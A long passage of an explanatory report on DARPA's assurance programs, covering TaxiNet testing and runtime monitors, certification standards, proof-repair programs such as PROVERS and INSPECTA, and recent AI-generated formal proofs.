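Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote a short Scenic program for TaxiNet that varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's distance along the runway, offset from the centerline and heading. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course. An engineer can understand a counterexample in these terms, such as "3 p.m. with a clear sky", and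 it could easily happen, whereas one made by altering individual pixels might never occur.

TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds in X-Plane, a flight simulator. Because many runs started off the line, the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters of it and then had to stay there. VerifAI gives each run a score for how close it came to failing. Under a simpler rule of staying within 1.5 meters throughout, the score is 1.5 minus the largest deviation, so a run that strays 4 meters scores −2.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to look for scenes in which TaxiNet is likely to fail.

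Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the network's weak points themselves. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

Plotting the scores against each of the six quantities revealed three patterns. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 meters down the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. Finally, its performance was erratic on clear afternoons, even though the picture is bright then. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared. They also reran the failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, and the controller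 passed every time, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

### What retraining changed

The researchers used Scenic to generate new training sets, each the same size as the original, and trained three new versions.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
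| Retrained with extra scenes from the trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining fixed the problems with shadows and early mornings, but only partly fixed the one at the intersection. The last version rarely left the runway there, but it still usually strayed several meters. It also did worse than the other two retrained versions along the rest of the runway.

Fremont and colleagues also tried to repair a network by training it further on examples of its failures. They started with the version that passed 82% of runs and added 20% more images. With extra images of ordinary scenes, it passed 85%. With images from a distribution that VerifAI had learned to concentrate on failures, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection it fell to 73%. The researchers could only measure this overall decline, whereas in ordinary software an engineer can usually trace how a fix for one bug introduced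 another.

They acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The starting positions were also harder than those of a normal taxi run, so the percentages do not predict how often a real aircraft would fail.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses one runway excursion per million taxi operations as an example of an aviation safety target. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, a tester would need about three million independent runs without an excursion. At 30 seconds each, they would take nearly three years. A large computer cluster could simulate these runs quickly, but the result would apply only to the mix of scenes that the Scenic program generates and X-Plane renders.

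### A monitor for TaxiNet

A monitor can catch some of the failures that remain after retraining. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used VerifAI to build one in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. They ran 500 simulations and labeled each moment by whether the aircraft would be close to the centerline shortly afterward. They then used these labels to train a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions that an engineer can read and check. The tree could use only information that would be available and reliable in service, so they left out the camera image and TaxiNet's own estimates.

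The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons, consistent with the earlier finding about shadows. But the aircraft still ran off course near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks covered the centerline. The researchers had dropped a single tire mark from the 2020 experiments because it hardly affected TaxiNet, so the length of the marked stretch apparently matters.

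A second tree also took account of skid marks over the last ten time steps. When the aircraft had been on a marked stretch for that long, the monitor switched to a backup controller, a simple program that imitated a human pilot. The backup steered back to the center, and TaxiNet resumed control after the marks ended. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with sample runs instead of new failure rates, so it is hard to compare with the improvement from retraining.

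### Detecting unfamiliar images

The second tree worked because somebody had thought of skid marks. Out-of-distribution detection needs no such list, because it measures how much a new input differs from the training data as a whole. Vanderbilt's team developed a version for vehicles, which Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) describe in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. It works as follows:

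1. A second network learns from the training images to give any image a strangeness score. In one version, the network compresses an image and reconstructs it, and the score is the reconstruction error. Unfamiliar images tend to come out badly.
2. The engineers score a separate set of ordinary images, called the calibration set.
3. In operation, the detector scores each new image and computes *p*, the fraction of calibration images that are at least as strange.
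4. It raises an alarm if *p* is below a threshold ε.

The threshold ε sets the false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration images and an ε of 0.001, the detector raises an alarm only if the new image is stranger than all 999. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to be the strangest, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000.

This argument works for any strangeness score, even a useless one. A poor score lets more unfamiliar images through without causing more false alarms, and the threshold doesn't limit how many get through.

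At 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 images interrupts the mission every 100 seconds on average. If each alarm stops the aircraft for 30 seconds, it is stopped unnecessarily for nearly a quarter of the time. To reduce this to one false alarm in ten hours, engineers would need a rate of 1 in 360,000, and therefore about 360,000 calibration images. With the stricter threshold, the monitor would also miss more of the images it should flag.

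Cai and Koutsoukos reduce the problem by combining evidence from several scores. Each *p* contributes a factor *a* · *p*^(*a*−1), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies these factors and averages the product over all values of *a*. With *a* fixed at 0.5, a *p* of 0.01 gives a factor of 5 and a *p* of 0.5 gives about 0.7. One *p* of 0.01 and nine of 0.5 then give a product of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give nearly ten million. One version of the detector gets its ten scores from ten slightly different reconstructions of the same image, and the other from ten successive images.

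Researchers tested the detectors on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car used a network, trained only in light rain, to estimate the distance to a stopped car ahead. In one run with heavier rain, the network's error reached almost 11 meters and the car crashed. Over 200 runs, the detectors caught all 92 that went beyond the training conditions and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. Detection took between 0.6 and 1 second on average, during which a car at 95 kilometers per hour covers 15 to 30 meters.

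The detection results are good, but there is little evidence on false alarms. If the runs lasted about seven seconds, like the one the researchers describe in detail, the 108 ordinary runs total about 13 minutes of driving. The researchers also set the final alarm level by experiment, so the 1-in-1,000 argument doesn't apply to it. Successive video images also resemble one another, which weakens the statistical basis for combining them.

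Unusual inputs are also not always dangerous. In a second test, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

Asaadi and colleagues, working on TaxiNet under the same program, tried to measure danger more directly. Their model combined the camera image, TaxiNet's estimates and the aircraft's recent motion to calculate the probability that the aircraft was within 2 meters of the centerline. If the probability of being outside that limit reached 30%, the model classified the aircraft as out of bounds. Boeing's engineers helped choose this threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. The system used the probabilities to issue commands to continue, slow down or stop.

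In one test, a version of TaxiNet trained only in clear weather operated under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was out of bounds, TaxiNet's own estimate showed this only 1% of the time, while the model caught 99% of these cases. But the model also flagged 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was in bounds. In three other tests, the model missed no out-of-bounds cases and raised no false alarms.

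### Proving that the switch is safe

An alarm is useful only if something safe can take over. The standard design for runtime assurance, called Simplex, uses a decision module to switch between the neural network and a trusted backup controller. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) describes SOTER, a Berkeley framework that Assured Autonomy helped to fund, which lets programmers build such modules for robots.

The appeal of Simplex is that a safety proof need not mention the network at all. Let *R* be a set of safe states from which the backup can recover. Engineers have to prove two things:

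- From any state in *R*, the backup controller keeps the vehicle in *R*.
- If the decision module leaves the network in control, the vehicle will still be in *R* the next time the module can switch, whatever the network does.

A vehicle that starts in *R* will then never leave it. The survey drone's altitude rule already has this form. *R* is every height of 30 meters or more, and the backup's 3-meter climb cancels the worst gust. A network limited to descending 5 meters a second may control the drone at 38 meters or above, because a second of descent and the worst gust leave it no lower than 38 − 5 − 3 = 30 meters. If the switch takes an extra second to act, the drone could lose those 8 meters twice, so the threshold has to rise to 46 meters and the backup takes over more often.

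The proof assumes that the decision module has the true height. A taxiing aircraft needs its distance from the centerline, which TaxiNet estimates, so the monitor must get that distance from another source. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the system Collins Aerospace built for Boeing's aircraft. One monitor tracked the aircraft by GPS, and another found the painted line with conventional image processing. If both were unavailable, a third used acceleration measurements. A selector picked the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager ordered the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops.

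Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. It also reused AGREE and Resolute, the contract and assurance-case tools from HACMS. The team tested the design with a badly trained network, such as one that had trained only on morning data but was steering the aircraft at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened before the aircraft left the safe area.

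Cofer himself questions whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could in this case because a runway has a painted line and a known position. Finding them would be much harder for a network that has to recognize people or interpret a crowded street. Even so, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) rates runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

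The backup must also work when the sensors fail. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) models this as a game in which the vehicle commits to a path and an unseen obstacle then moves in the most dangerous way it can. The kernel is the set of states from which the vehicle can still stay safe. A vehicle that remains inside it is guaranteed to be safe even if it loses sight of the obstacle at any moment.

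### Keeping the assurance case current

Assurance cases traditionally do not change after a system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarizes this view as holding that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. This is too strict for a system whose surroundings or network may change. Asaadi and colleagues propose two kinds of update. During a mission, a computer recalculates probabilities and acts on them. Engineers revise the written argument between missions, because its purpose is to convince people.

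Denney and Pai developed the second kind further in work for NASA. They are concerned about "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax precautions because nothing has gone wrong. An airport might let TaxiNet keep control a little longer before the backup takes over, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. They propose attaching a measurable indicator to each safeguard in the assurance case and recalculating the risk from operating records.

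As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network fails in one taxi operation in 100, the backup fails to take over one time in 1,000, and emergency braking fails one time in 10. If these failures are independent, an aircraft leaves the runway once in a million operations. Over the next 100,000 operations, the backup is needed 1,000 times and fails five times instead of the expected one. The estimated risk is now five times the target, but there is still a 59% chance that emergency braking worked all five times and no aircraft left the runway, so someone counting only accidents would probably miss the increase. Five failures are a small sample, but they are a good reason to reopen the assurance case.

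### Demonstrations in the air, on land and underwater

DARPA reported on the first phase in January 2020, after 18 months of work. In the air project, the teams from Berkeley, Collins and the contractor SGT tested their tools in a simulator and on a small aircraft belonging to Boeing. During a live taxi test, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the testers degraded or blocked the camera feed, the system stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

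HRL and the Army used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL's tools first computed conditions under which the AI might behave dangerously, and simulations confirmed that these conditions led to unsafe behavior. The vehicle then followed a planned path around obstacles. A learned component, verified for some mathematical properties, separated the ground from everything else in the vehicle's laser scans.

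Vanderbilt, the University of Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman had an underwater vehicle inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map. The vehicle needed only basic instructions and did in one mission what would normally take several, which saved time and energy. Vanderbilt also built a small wheeled robot as a stand-in that moves much like an underwater vehicle and carries sonar and laser sensors.

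DARPA gave no failure rates for any of these trials. The trials showed that the tools could run on real vehicles and respond to a few planned problems. Neema, the program manager, said important work remained before real-world use, and set Phase 2 goals of handling more hazards, larger systems and changes in the environment.

For Phase 2, Boeing and Collins moved from taxiing to collision avoidance in flight. The new network had two hidden layers of 256 units and planned a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports that the network trained on about a million simulated encounters, roughly three years of flying, and succeeded in 98% of 10,000 further encounters. Most failures began with the other aircraft already too close. The other aircraft never changed course and its position was known exactly,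 but even in these simulations the researchers concluded that the network needed a safety layer on top.

In 2021 the team demonstrated the system live near Moses Lake, Washington, with a Cessna Caravan. In the design Cofer (2023) presents in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The runtime assurance system predicts where both aircraft will go, checks the separation between them and selects a plan. The team's test scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

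This network takes only eight numbers as input, so the team could also analyze it with Marabou. They proved that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. They also found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum allowed distance. Cofer expected aviation authorities to be able to approve small networks like this one, or networks whose failure would do little harm, well before vision networks like TaxiNet.

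### DARPA's verdict

In June 2022, while Assured Autonomy was still running, DARPA assessed it in the call for proposals for ANSR. The agency credited the researchers with tools that explore a system's behavior comprehensively, monitors that detect when a network's inputs or behavior are not what they should be, and a framework for assurance cases. These tools had made it faster to find defects in learned components.

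DARPA was less satisfied with what happened after someone found a defect. The only repair was retraining, which might neither remove the defect nor help the network cope with new situations. Runtime assurance kept vehicles safe, but a network that often failed would often trigger the fallback, which could prevent the vehicle from completing its mission. The TaxiNet results support both criticisms, although DARPA had a reason to stress them because it was making the case for a new program. Training on more pictures of the intersection made the network worse, and the model that caught 99% of the dangerous cases also flagged a fifth of the safe ones. DARPA concluded that better testing and monitoring would not be enough and that the learning algorithms had to change.

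## Making formal methods usable for certifying defense software, 2018–2026

HACMS depended on some of the few people who could verify an operating system, and most defense contractors employ nobody like them. According to DARPA's brochure on formal methods, some techniques need a high level of expertise, training takes time, and the tools are less polished than the ones engineers are used to. From 2018 the agency funded programs that each took on part of the problem: deciding what to prove, reading untrusted input safely, replacing pieces of old code, and satisfying the officials who approve software for use. In 2023 it started PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary engineers do the proving.

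### CASE and the requirements that no test can check

Contractors usually look for security problems by hiring people to attack a nearly finished system, by which point changing the design is expensive. According to Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019), tests also cannot confirm that a system meets all its security requirements, because these often state what it "shall not" do.

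Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) was meant to make the HACMS approach repeatable for ordinary systems engineers, as Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, describes. The Collins toolset, BriefCASE, works on an AADL model of the system, as the HACMS tools did:

1. Analysis tools examine the model and propose security requirements. If messages from an open radio link reach the route planner, for example, a tool might propose that the planner receive only well-formed messages.
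2. The engineer chooses a standard change to the design that would meet the requirement, such as putting a filter between the radio and the planner, and BriefCASE edits the model.
3. BriefCASE generates the filter from a formal specification, using CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler.
4. The HACMS tools AGREE and Resolute recheck the contracts and rebuild the assurance case, and other tools generate the code that connects everything on seL4.

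CASE engineers choose these changes from a menu, whereas in HACMS a specialist would have made each of them by hand. The CASE tools keep the model, the code and the assurance argument consistent.

Collins tried the method on a simple drone, then on an Air Force software package for planning drone missions, and finally on the mission computers of the CH-47 Chinook transport helicopter. The last demonstration connected wireless devices for pilots and soldiers to the helicopter's existing avionics networks, according to *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*. The test was realistic because the Army wants such devices and each one gives an attacker a new way in. It showed that the tools could handle a real military design, a weaker result than the six weeks of failed attacks on the Little Bird.

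The weak point of CASE is its first step, in which tools propose requirements. A tool can propose them only for the kinds of weakness its makers thought to describe, and an engineer who relies on it may not notice what is missing. To address this, the program's evaluators planned to run their own formal verification on properties the developers had not covered, and to look for flaws where one proof ends and another begins.

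### Safer parsers and replacement parts

The message filter in CASE is a small parser, software that converts incoming data into a form a program can use. Parsers are attractive targets because they handle whatever an outsider sends. Programmers usually write them by hand in C, and mistakes in that code can let an attacker use a malicious file to take over the program that opens it.

Safe Documents (SafeDocs), which DARPA announced in 2018, dealt with file formats such as PDF that have grown complicated and ambiguous over the years. For example, a file may give the length of a picture as 1,000 bytes but place the marker for its end after 1,200. If a virus scanner uses the stated length and a document viewer uses the marker, they can read different contents from the same file. Researchers first had to find out how files and programs used the formats in practice, and one team collected nearly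 8 million PDFs from the web to do this. They then described the format in machine-readable form, removed ambiguities, and simplified it until automated tools could verify a parser for it. SafeDocs produced verified, memory-safe parsers for common document formats, as well as scanners that only accept or reject a file.

DARPA estimates that roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in the main public catalog of software flaws are related to parsing. "Related to" is a loose standard, but even half that share would justify the effort of verifying parsers. A verified parser still doesn't block harmful messages that are well-formed. For example, any correct parser for the MAVLink protocol would accept the harmful drone commands that Amorim and colleagues studied.

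Both CASE and SafeDocs are easiest to apply to new components, but the Defense Department mostly has old ones. V-SPELLS (Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software) began around 2020 and tried to make it safe to replace one part of an old program at a time. Its tools analyze the existing code to recover what a part does and how the rest of the program uses it. They express this in a small language suited to the job, so an engineer can make changes there instead of editing thousands of lines of C. The tools then generate a new part and try to prove that it is compatible with the rest of the program.

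Compatibility is hard to define for old software because other code may depend on behavior that nobody intended. For example, an old parser may accept two-digit years by accident, and a billing program may rely on that. A replacement parser that follows the written format exactly would then break the billing program. V-SPELLS tools can recover such behavior only from the code they are given, which may not include the outside programs that depend on it.

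### What a certifier asks for

Software for civil aircraft normally has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts. US military aircraft have their own airworthiness authorities, which often use DO-178C or borrow from it. The standard sets objectives for the whole development process, with more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm.

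| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | – |

Developers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Suppose the survey drone may descend only if its height is at least 38 meters and its altimeter is working. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the height too low, and one with only the altimeter broken. If no test reaches some of the code, either a requirement is missing or that code shouldn't be there.

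A supplement called DO-333, published at the same time, lets developers use formal analysis in place of many reviews and some of the tests. They have to meet several conditions:

- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound.
- The developers must justify every assumption.
- If they prove something about the source code, they must also show that it remains true of the compiled program.
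- Where a proof replaces tests, they must find another way to show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing extra.
- They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

The two-case proof of the altitude rule would meet very little of this. A certifier would ask which hazard the 30-meter limit came from, who reviewed it independently, what the drone should do when the altimeter fails, and whether the control program contains code for anything besides the rule. The developers would have to qualify the proof tool or check its results some other way, and produce records showing that they installed the version they proved. All of these questions concern how the proof connects to the requirements and to the delivered machine. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in verified systems at these connections.

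DARPA's Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) program, which began in 2019, addressed the work of assembling certification evidence. For a large system, people gather this evidence by hand from requirements documents, test logs, design models and analysis reports. Some ARCOS teams built tools to extract or generate evidence. General Electric's research laboratory built a database called RACK to store the evidence and the links between its parts, such as which test checks which requirement. An engineer can query it for every requirement without a passing test. Other tools drafted assurance cases from the database. A Honeywell team based its tool on Assurance 2.0, a proposal for stricter assurance cases, and translated the argument into logical rules so that software could search for gaps and contradictions.

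This kind of checking is good for finding missing evidence but not for judging whether the evidence is sound. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, had many documents in the right places, but the evidence in them was poor. It is also hard to judge how much ARCOS or V-SPELLS achieved, because apparently neither program published how much time its tools saved on a real certification or upgrade.

### PROVERS and the repair of proofs

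Contractors still have to change software after its proof is accepted. De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that any change could make a proof useless, and this remained the main practical obstacle. DARPA's *PROVERS* (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) describes a 42-month program to reduce the work of repairing proofs and to make formal methods accessible to ordinary developers and systems engineers. The program followed PEARLS, a smaller project that used machine learning to write and maintain proofs.

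A change to the software can make the theorem false or break only the text of its proof. If a customer wants the survey drone to descend by up to 6 meters a second instead of 5, the first case of the proof gives 38 − 6 − 3 = 29, so the drone can break the rule. No new proof can fix that design, and an engineer has to raise the threshold to 39. If a programmer instead renames a variable or splits a procedure in two, the theorem stays true, but a proof script that refers to the old code stops working. A tool can often repair such a script automatically. The tool doesn't need to be reliable, because the proof assistant checks the result, but it should not alter the theorem to make the proof succeed.

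DARPA based its hopes partly on Amazon's experience with s2n, the code that encrypts connections to many of its services. Over one year, Amazon's tools automatically corrected the proofs after 953 of 956 code changes, and proof engineers had to step in for only the other three. DARPA gives this example in its guidance for bidders, *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). However, most changes to a mature library are probably small, and a new requirement for a drone could affect much more of a proof.

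The program pairs each team of tool builders with one contractor that supplies a real system. To give the tools something to repair, the contractor must also supply changes to that system, about two in the first phase, four in the second and two in the third. A red team spends two to four weeks on each security assessment, and Sandia, a federally funded research center, evaluates the tools.

In the first phase, experts in formal methods can help without limit. By the third phase, people with ordinary engineering degrees and no training in proof have to run the demonstration themselves. The tools record how people use them, and the evaluators look for "friction", the effort an engineer needs to start using a tool and keep using it. HACMS had tested whether Boeing's engineers could apply the tools, but with the researchers close at hand.

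PROVERS measures proof repair by the percentage of proof lines that someone has to change by hand. One prospective bidder pointed out that this number depends heavily on which software changes the contractor picks. DARPA answered that the measure would still reflect how much automation reduces expert work, but that doesn't remove the dependence on the contractor's choice. A team could also prepare for the changes, since they aren't meant to be surprises. A better test would have someone outside the team choose the changes and announce them late, as real customers do.

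### INSPECTA, from an English sentence to a running system

Collins leads INSPECTA, one of the PROVERS teams. Cofer (2024) describes the team's plan in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*. The restricted test system is RapidEdge, a Collins mission computer for small drones that soldiers or aircraft launch from tubes. It includes radios and must keep data at several classification levels separate, much as the AAMP7 did. DornerWorks, a smaller company, supplies an open system on the same family of hardware so that everyone can work on it.

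The INSPECTA tools connect each stage of development to the next. For example, the requirement for a heater control might be to turn the heater on below 36 degrees, off above 37, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

1. **Model.** An engineer describes the components and their connections in AADL or in SysML v2, a newer modeling language that more companies are likely to use.
2. **Contract.** Someone translates the English into GUMBO, a contract language from Kansas State University. The heater needs three cases: below 36 the output is *on*, above 37 it is *off*, and in between it equals the previous output. The last case also needs a variable to remember that output. AGREE, the HACMS contract checker, tests whether the contracts of all the components together give the behavior required of the whole system.
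3. **Code.** A tool called HAMR reads the model and generates the framework of the program, including the code through which components communicate. It also copies the contracts into the code. The programmer fills in the logic, for instance in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors.
4. **Proof.** Verus, a tool that Carnegie Mellon University contributes, checks the Rust code against its contract with SMT solvers. If the programmer had written "36 or below" for the first case, Verus would reject the code. At exactly 36 degrees with the heater off, the code turns it on, while the contract requires it to stay off.
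5. **Build.** HAMR produces the settings that place each component in its own partition on seL4 and allow only the connections in the model.

A programmer in this process writes contracts and code in familiar notation, without using a proof assistant. Proofs about the kernel itself still need one, so Proofcraft, a company that specializes in seL4, is separating the parts of those proofs that apply to every processor from the parts that are specific to one processor. Proofcraft aims to prove the general part once, under stated conditions, and have a tool check automatically that each new platform meets those conditions.

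The second step, turning English into an exact contract, is still a problem because it takes skill that most engineers don't have. Solvers can do most of the fourth step, and HAMR does the fifth.

### The incubator experiment

In May 2026 the Collins team reported trying to have AI write the contracts (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*). They used the Isolette, an incubator for newborns that is a worked example in a Federal Aviation Administration handbook. Its requirements take up 37 pages of a longer document and are spread across tables, figures and text.

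They first gave the files to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with no special help. It worked for more than half an hour but could not finish one block of GUMBO in SysML v2. It confused SysML v2, the new modeling language, with AADL and evidently had seen little GUMBO in training.

The researchers then gave the agent "meta-rules", written instructions for translating one pattern of English into one pattern of GUMBO. One rule turns "If *guard*, then *output* shall be *value*" into a contract case that assumes the guard and guarantees the value. Another adds a memory variable whenever a requirement states that something "shall not be changed". To make a rule, the team had the model propose a general pattern from a requirement whose contract had already been verified. They tested the pattern on a few other requirements and kept it if enough of the resulting contracts passed the verifier within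 a fixed budget. When a contract failed, the agent received the verifier's error message and tried again, up to a limit.

| | Codex alone | With rules and verifier feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No GUMBO block finished | All tasks done, more than 40 contracts |
| Time | More than 33 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Input tokens | 19 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | 85,000 | 51,800 |
| Reasoning tokens | 54,000 | 36,000 |

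In a second experiment, the guided agent wrote the control logic, repaired about 17 type errors and passed every verification check in under 20 minutes. It used about 3.3 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and people only had to approve the main steps.

This is one small example, reported by the tool's developers. The comparison also isn't quite fair because, according to the labels on the two recordings, the first run used GPT-5.1 and the second used GPT-5.2, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement. The Isolette incubator was both the source of the first verified examples and the benchmark, so rules that people refined on it should work well there. The agent wrote its code in Slang, a restricted form of Scala. Tahat and colleagues list Rust on seL4 and the DornerWorks drone software as the next steps, and the drone will be a much better test.

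Similar feedback loops have worked elsewhere. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a commercial language model writes SysML v2 from an English description, an industrial checker reports the errors, and the language model tries again until there are none. But the checker covers only names, types and cross-references, so a SysML model that describes the wrong system can still pass.

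The same risk affects the Isolette contracts. If an agent misreads a requirement when it writes the contract, and then writes code to match, the verifier will accept both. De Millo and colleagues warned about this lack of independence, and one agent can now write both the contract and the code within an hour. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) sorts such failures by how deep an inspector has to look. In the first kind, the verifier rejects the proof. In the second, it accepts a proof unconnected to the intended specification, which a simple automatic check can often catch. In the third, the proof is connected to the specification, but the specification is empty, as when "safe" is defined to be always true. Only someone who understands the requirement can find this third kind. The Collins approach at least leaves short contracts for an engineer to read, and Tahat and colleagues consider it folly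 to generate a "pile of code" that no developer understands.

### What happened to the cost of proof

Galois reported with some surprise in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex steps in a proof assistant but needed an expert to act as its project manager. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as reported in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

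The project avoided having to translate English by starting from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests popular libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each test program tries a finite number of inputs, but it can also serve as the statement of a theorem that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed check for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote proofs of this for 239 such programs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

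The proofs come to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression method, follows its published standard. It wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language. The interpreter matched ordinary Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases, which shows that a formal description also needs testing against the actual language.

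Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years. Comparing that with Claude's proofs somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because never crashing is a much weaker property than doing exactly what a long specification requires. The theorems also assume a single thread and a model of Linux on one type of processor, and they cover only the parts of each library that its test program uses. Even so, the effort needed for this kind of proof has fallen by a very large factor. The method works on compiled code, so nobody has to rewrite the software or trust the compiler. That matters because the department has many old programs, and V-SPELLS was designed before anyone could rely on such a method.

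Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind showed that AI could also prove deeper properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about the encryption library of the messaging service Signal. One theorem states that stealing current keys does not reveal earlier messages. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the library's unmodified machine code. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the specifications that people had approved.

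Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, three times the length of the C code in seL4, and someone has to get these right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the figures support their argument. Faster proof writing may also change the purpose of PROVERS. If an agent can write a new proof overnight, an engineer has less reason to repair the old one, and the percentage of lines that need manual changes stops being a useful measure. The contract languages and automatic builds become more valuable because they help people state what they want.

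### "Virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities"

DARPA claims in its brochure that formal methods can eliminate "virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities", and that its tools can do so for nearly all of the Defense Department's existing and future systems. The evidence is good for code covered by a proof, as seL4's record shows. In April 2026, a programmer used a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a compression program with a proof in Lean, and kirancodes.me reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code.

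*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the agent found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The main theorem is also less relevant to security than it looks. It states that decompressing a file recovers the original data if the program itself compressed that data, so it doesn't cover a malicious file that an attacker made some other way.

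DARPA's leading example of a threat only partly supports its claim. The brochure opens with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-sponsored group that got into American utilities and telecommunications networks. According to a footnote, the group works by "living off the land", using the legitimate tools already installed on its victims' networks. Verification could remove flaws that let such intruders in, but verified software would still carry out their commands once they had a valid account. It would also carry out the dangerous but authorized drone commands, and most proofs don't cover attacks through timing or hardware.

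The other difficulty is coverage. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, and only where there is a concrete plan for adoption. Military systems often have millions of lines. The amount of software that can be verified is growing quickly. The 123 libraries would have been out of reach when DARPA wrote its brochure, and OpenNET also lists a 2026 report that seL4's security proofs now extend to 64-bit ARM processors, the type in INSPECTA's test hardware. A defensible version of the claim is that, in the code the proofs cover, formal methods can remove nearly all vulnerabilities of the kinds someone has specified.

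Contractors also need a reason to do the work. At a meeting for PROVERS bidders, a speaker quoted a government audit's warning about security requirements: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." A bidder asked whether the program would address this. DARPA replied that PROVERS was about making formal methods more accessible and would not develop contract language.

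## ANSR and hybrid neural and symbolic AI, 2022–2026

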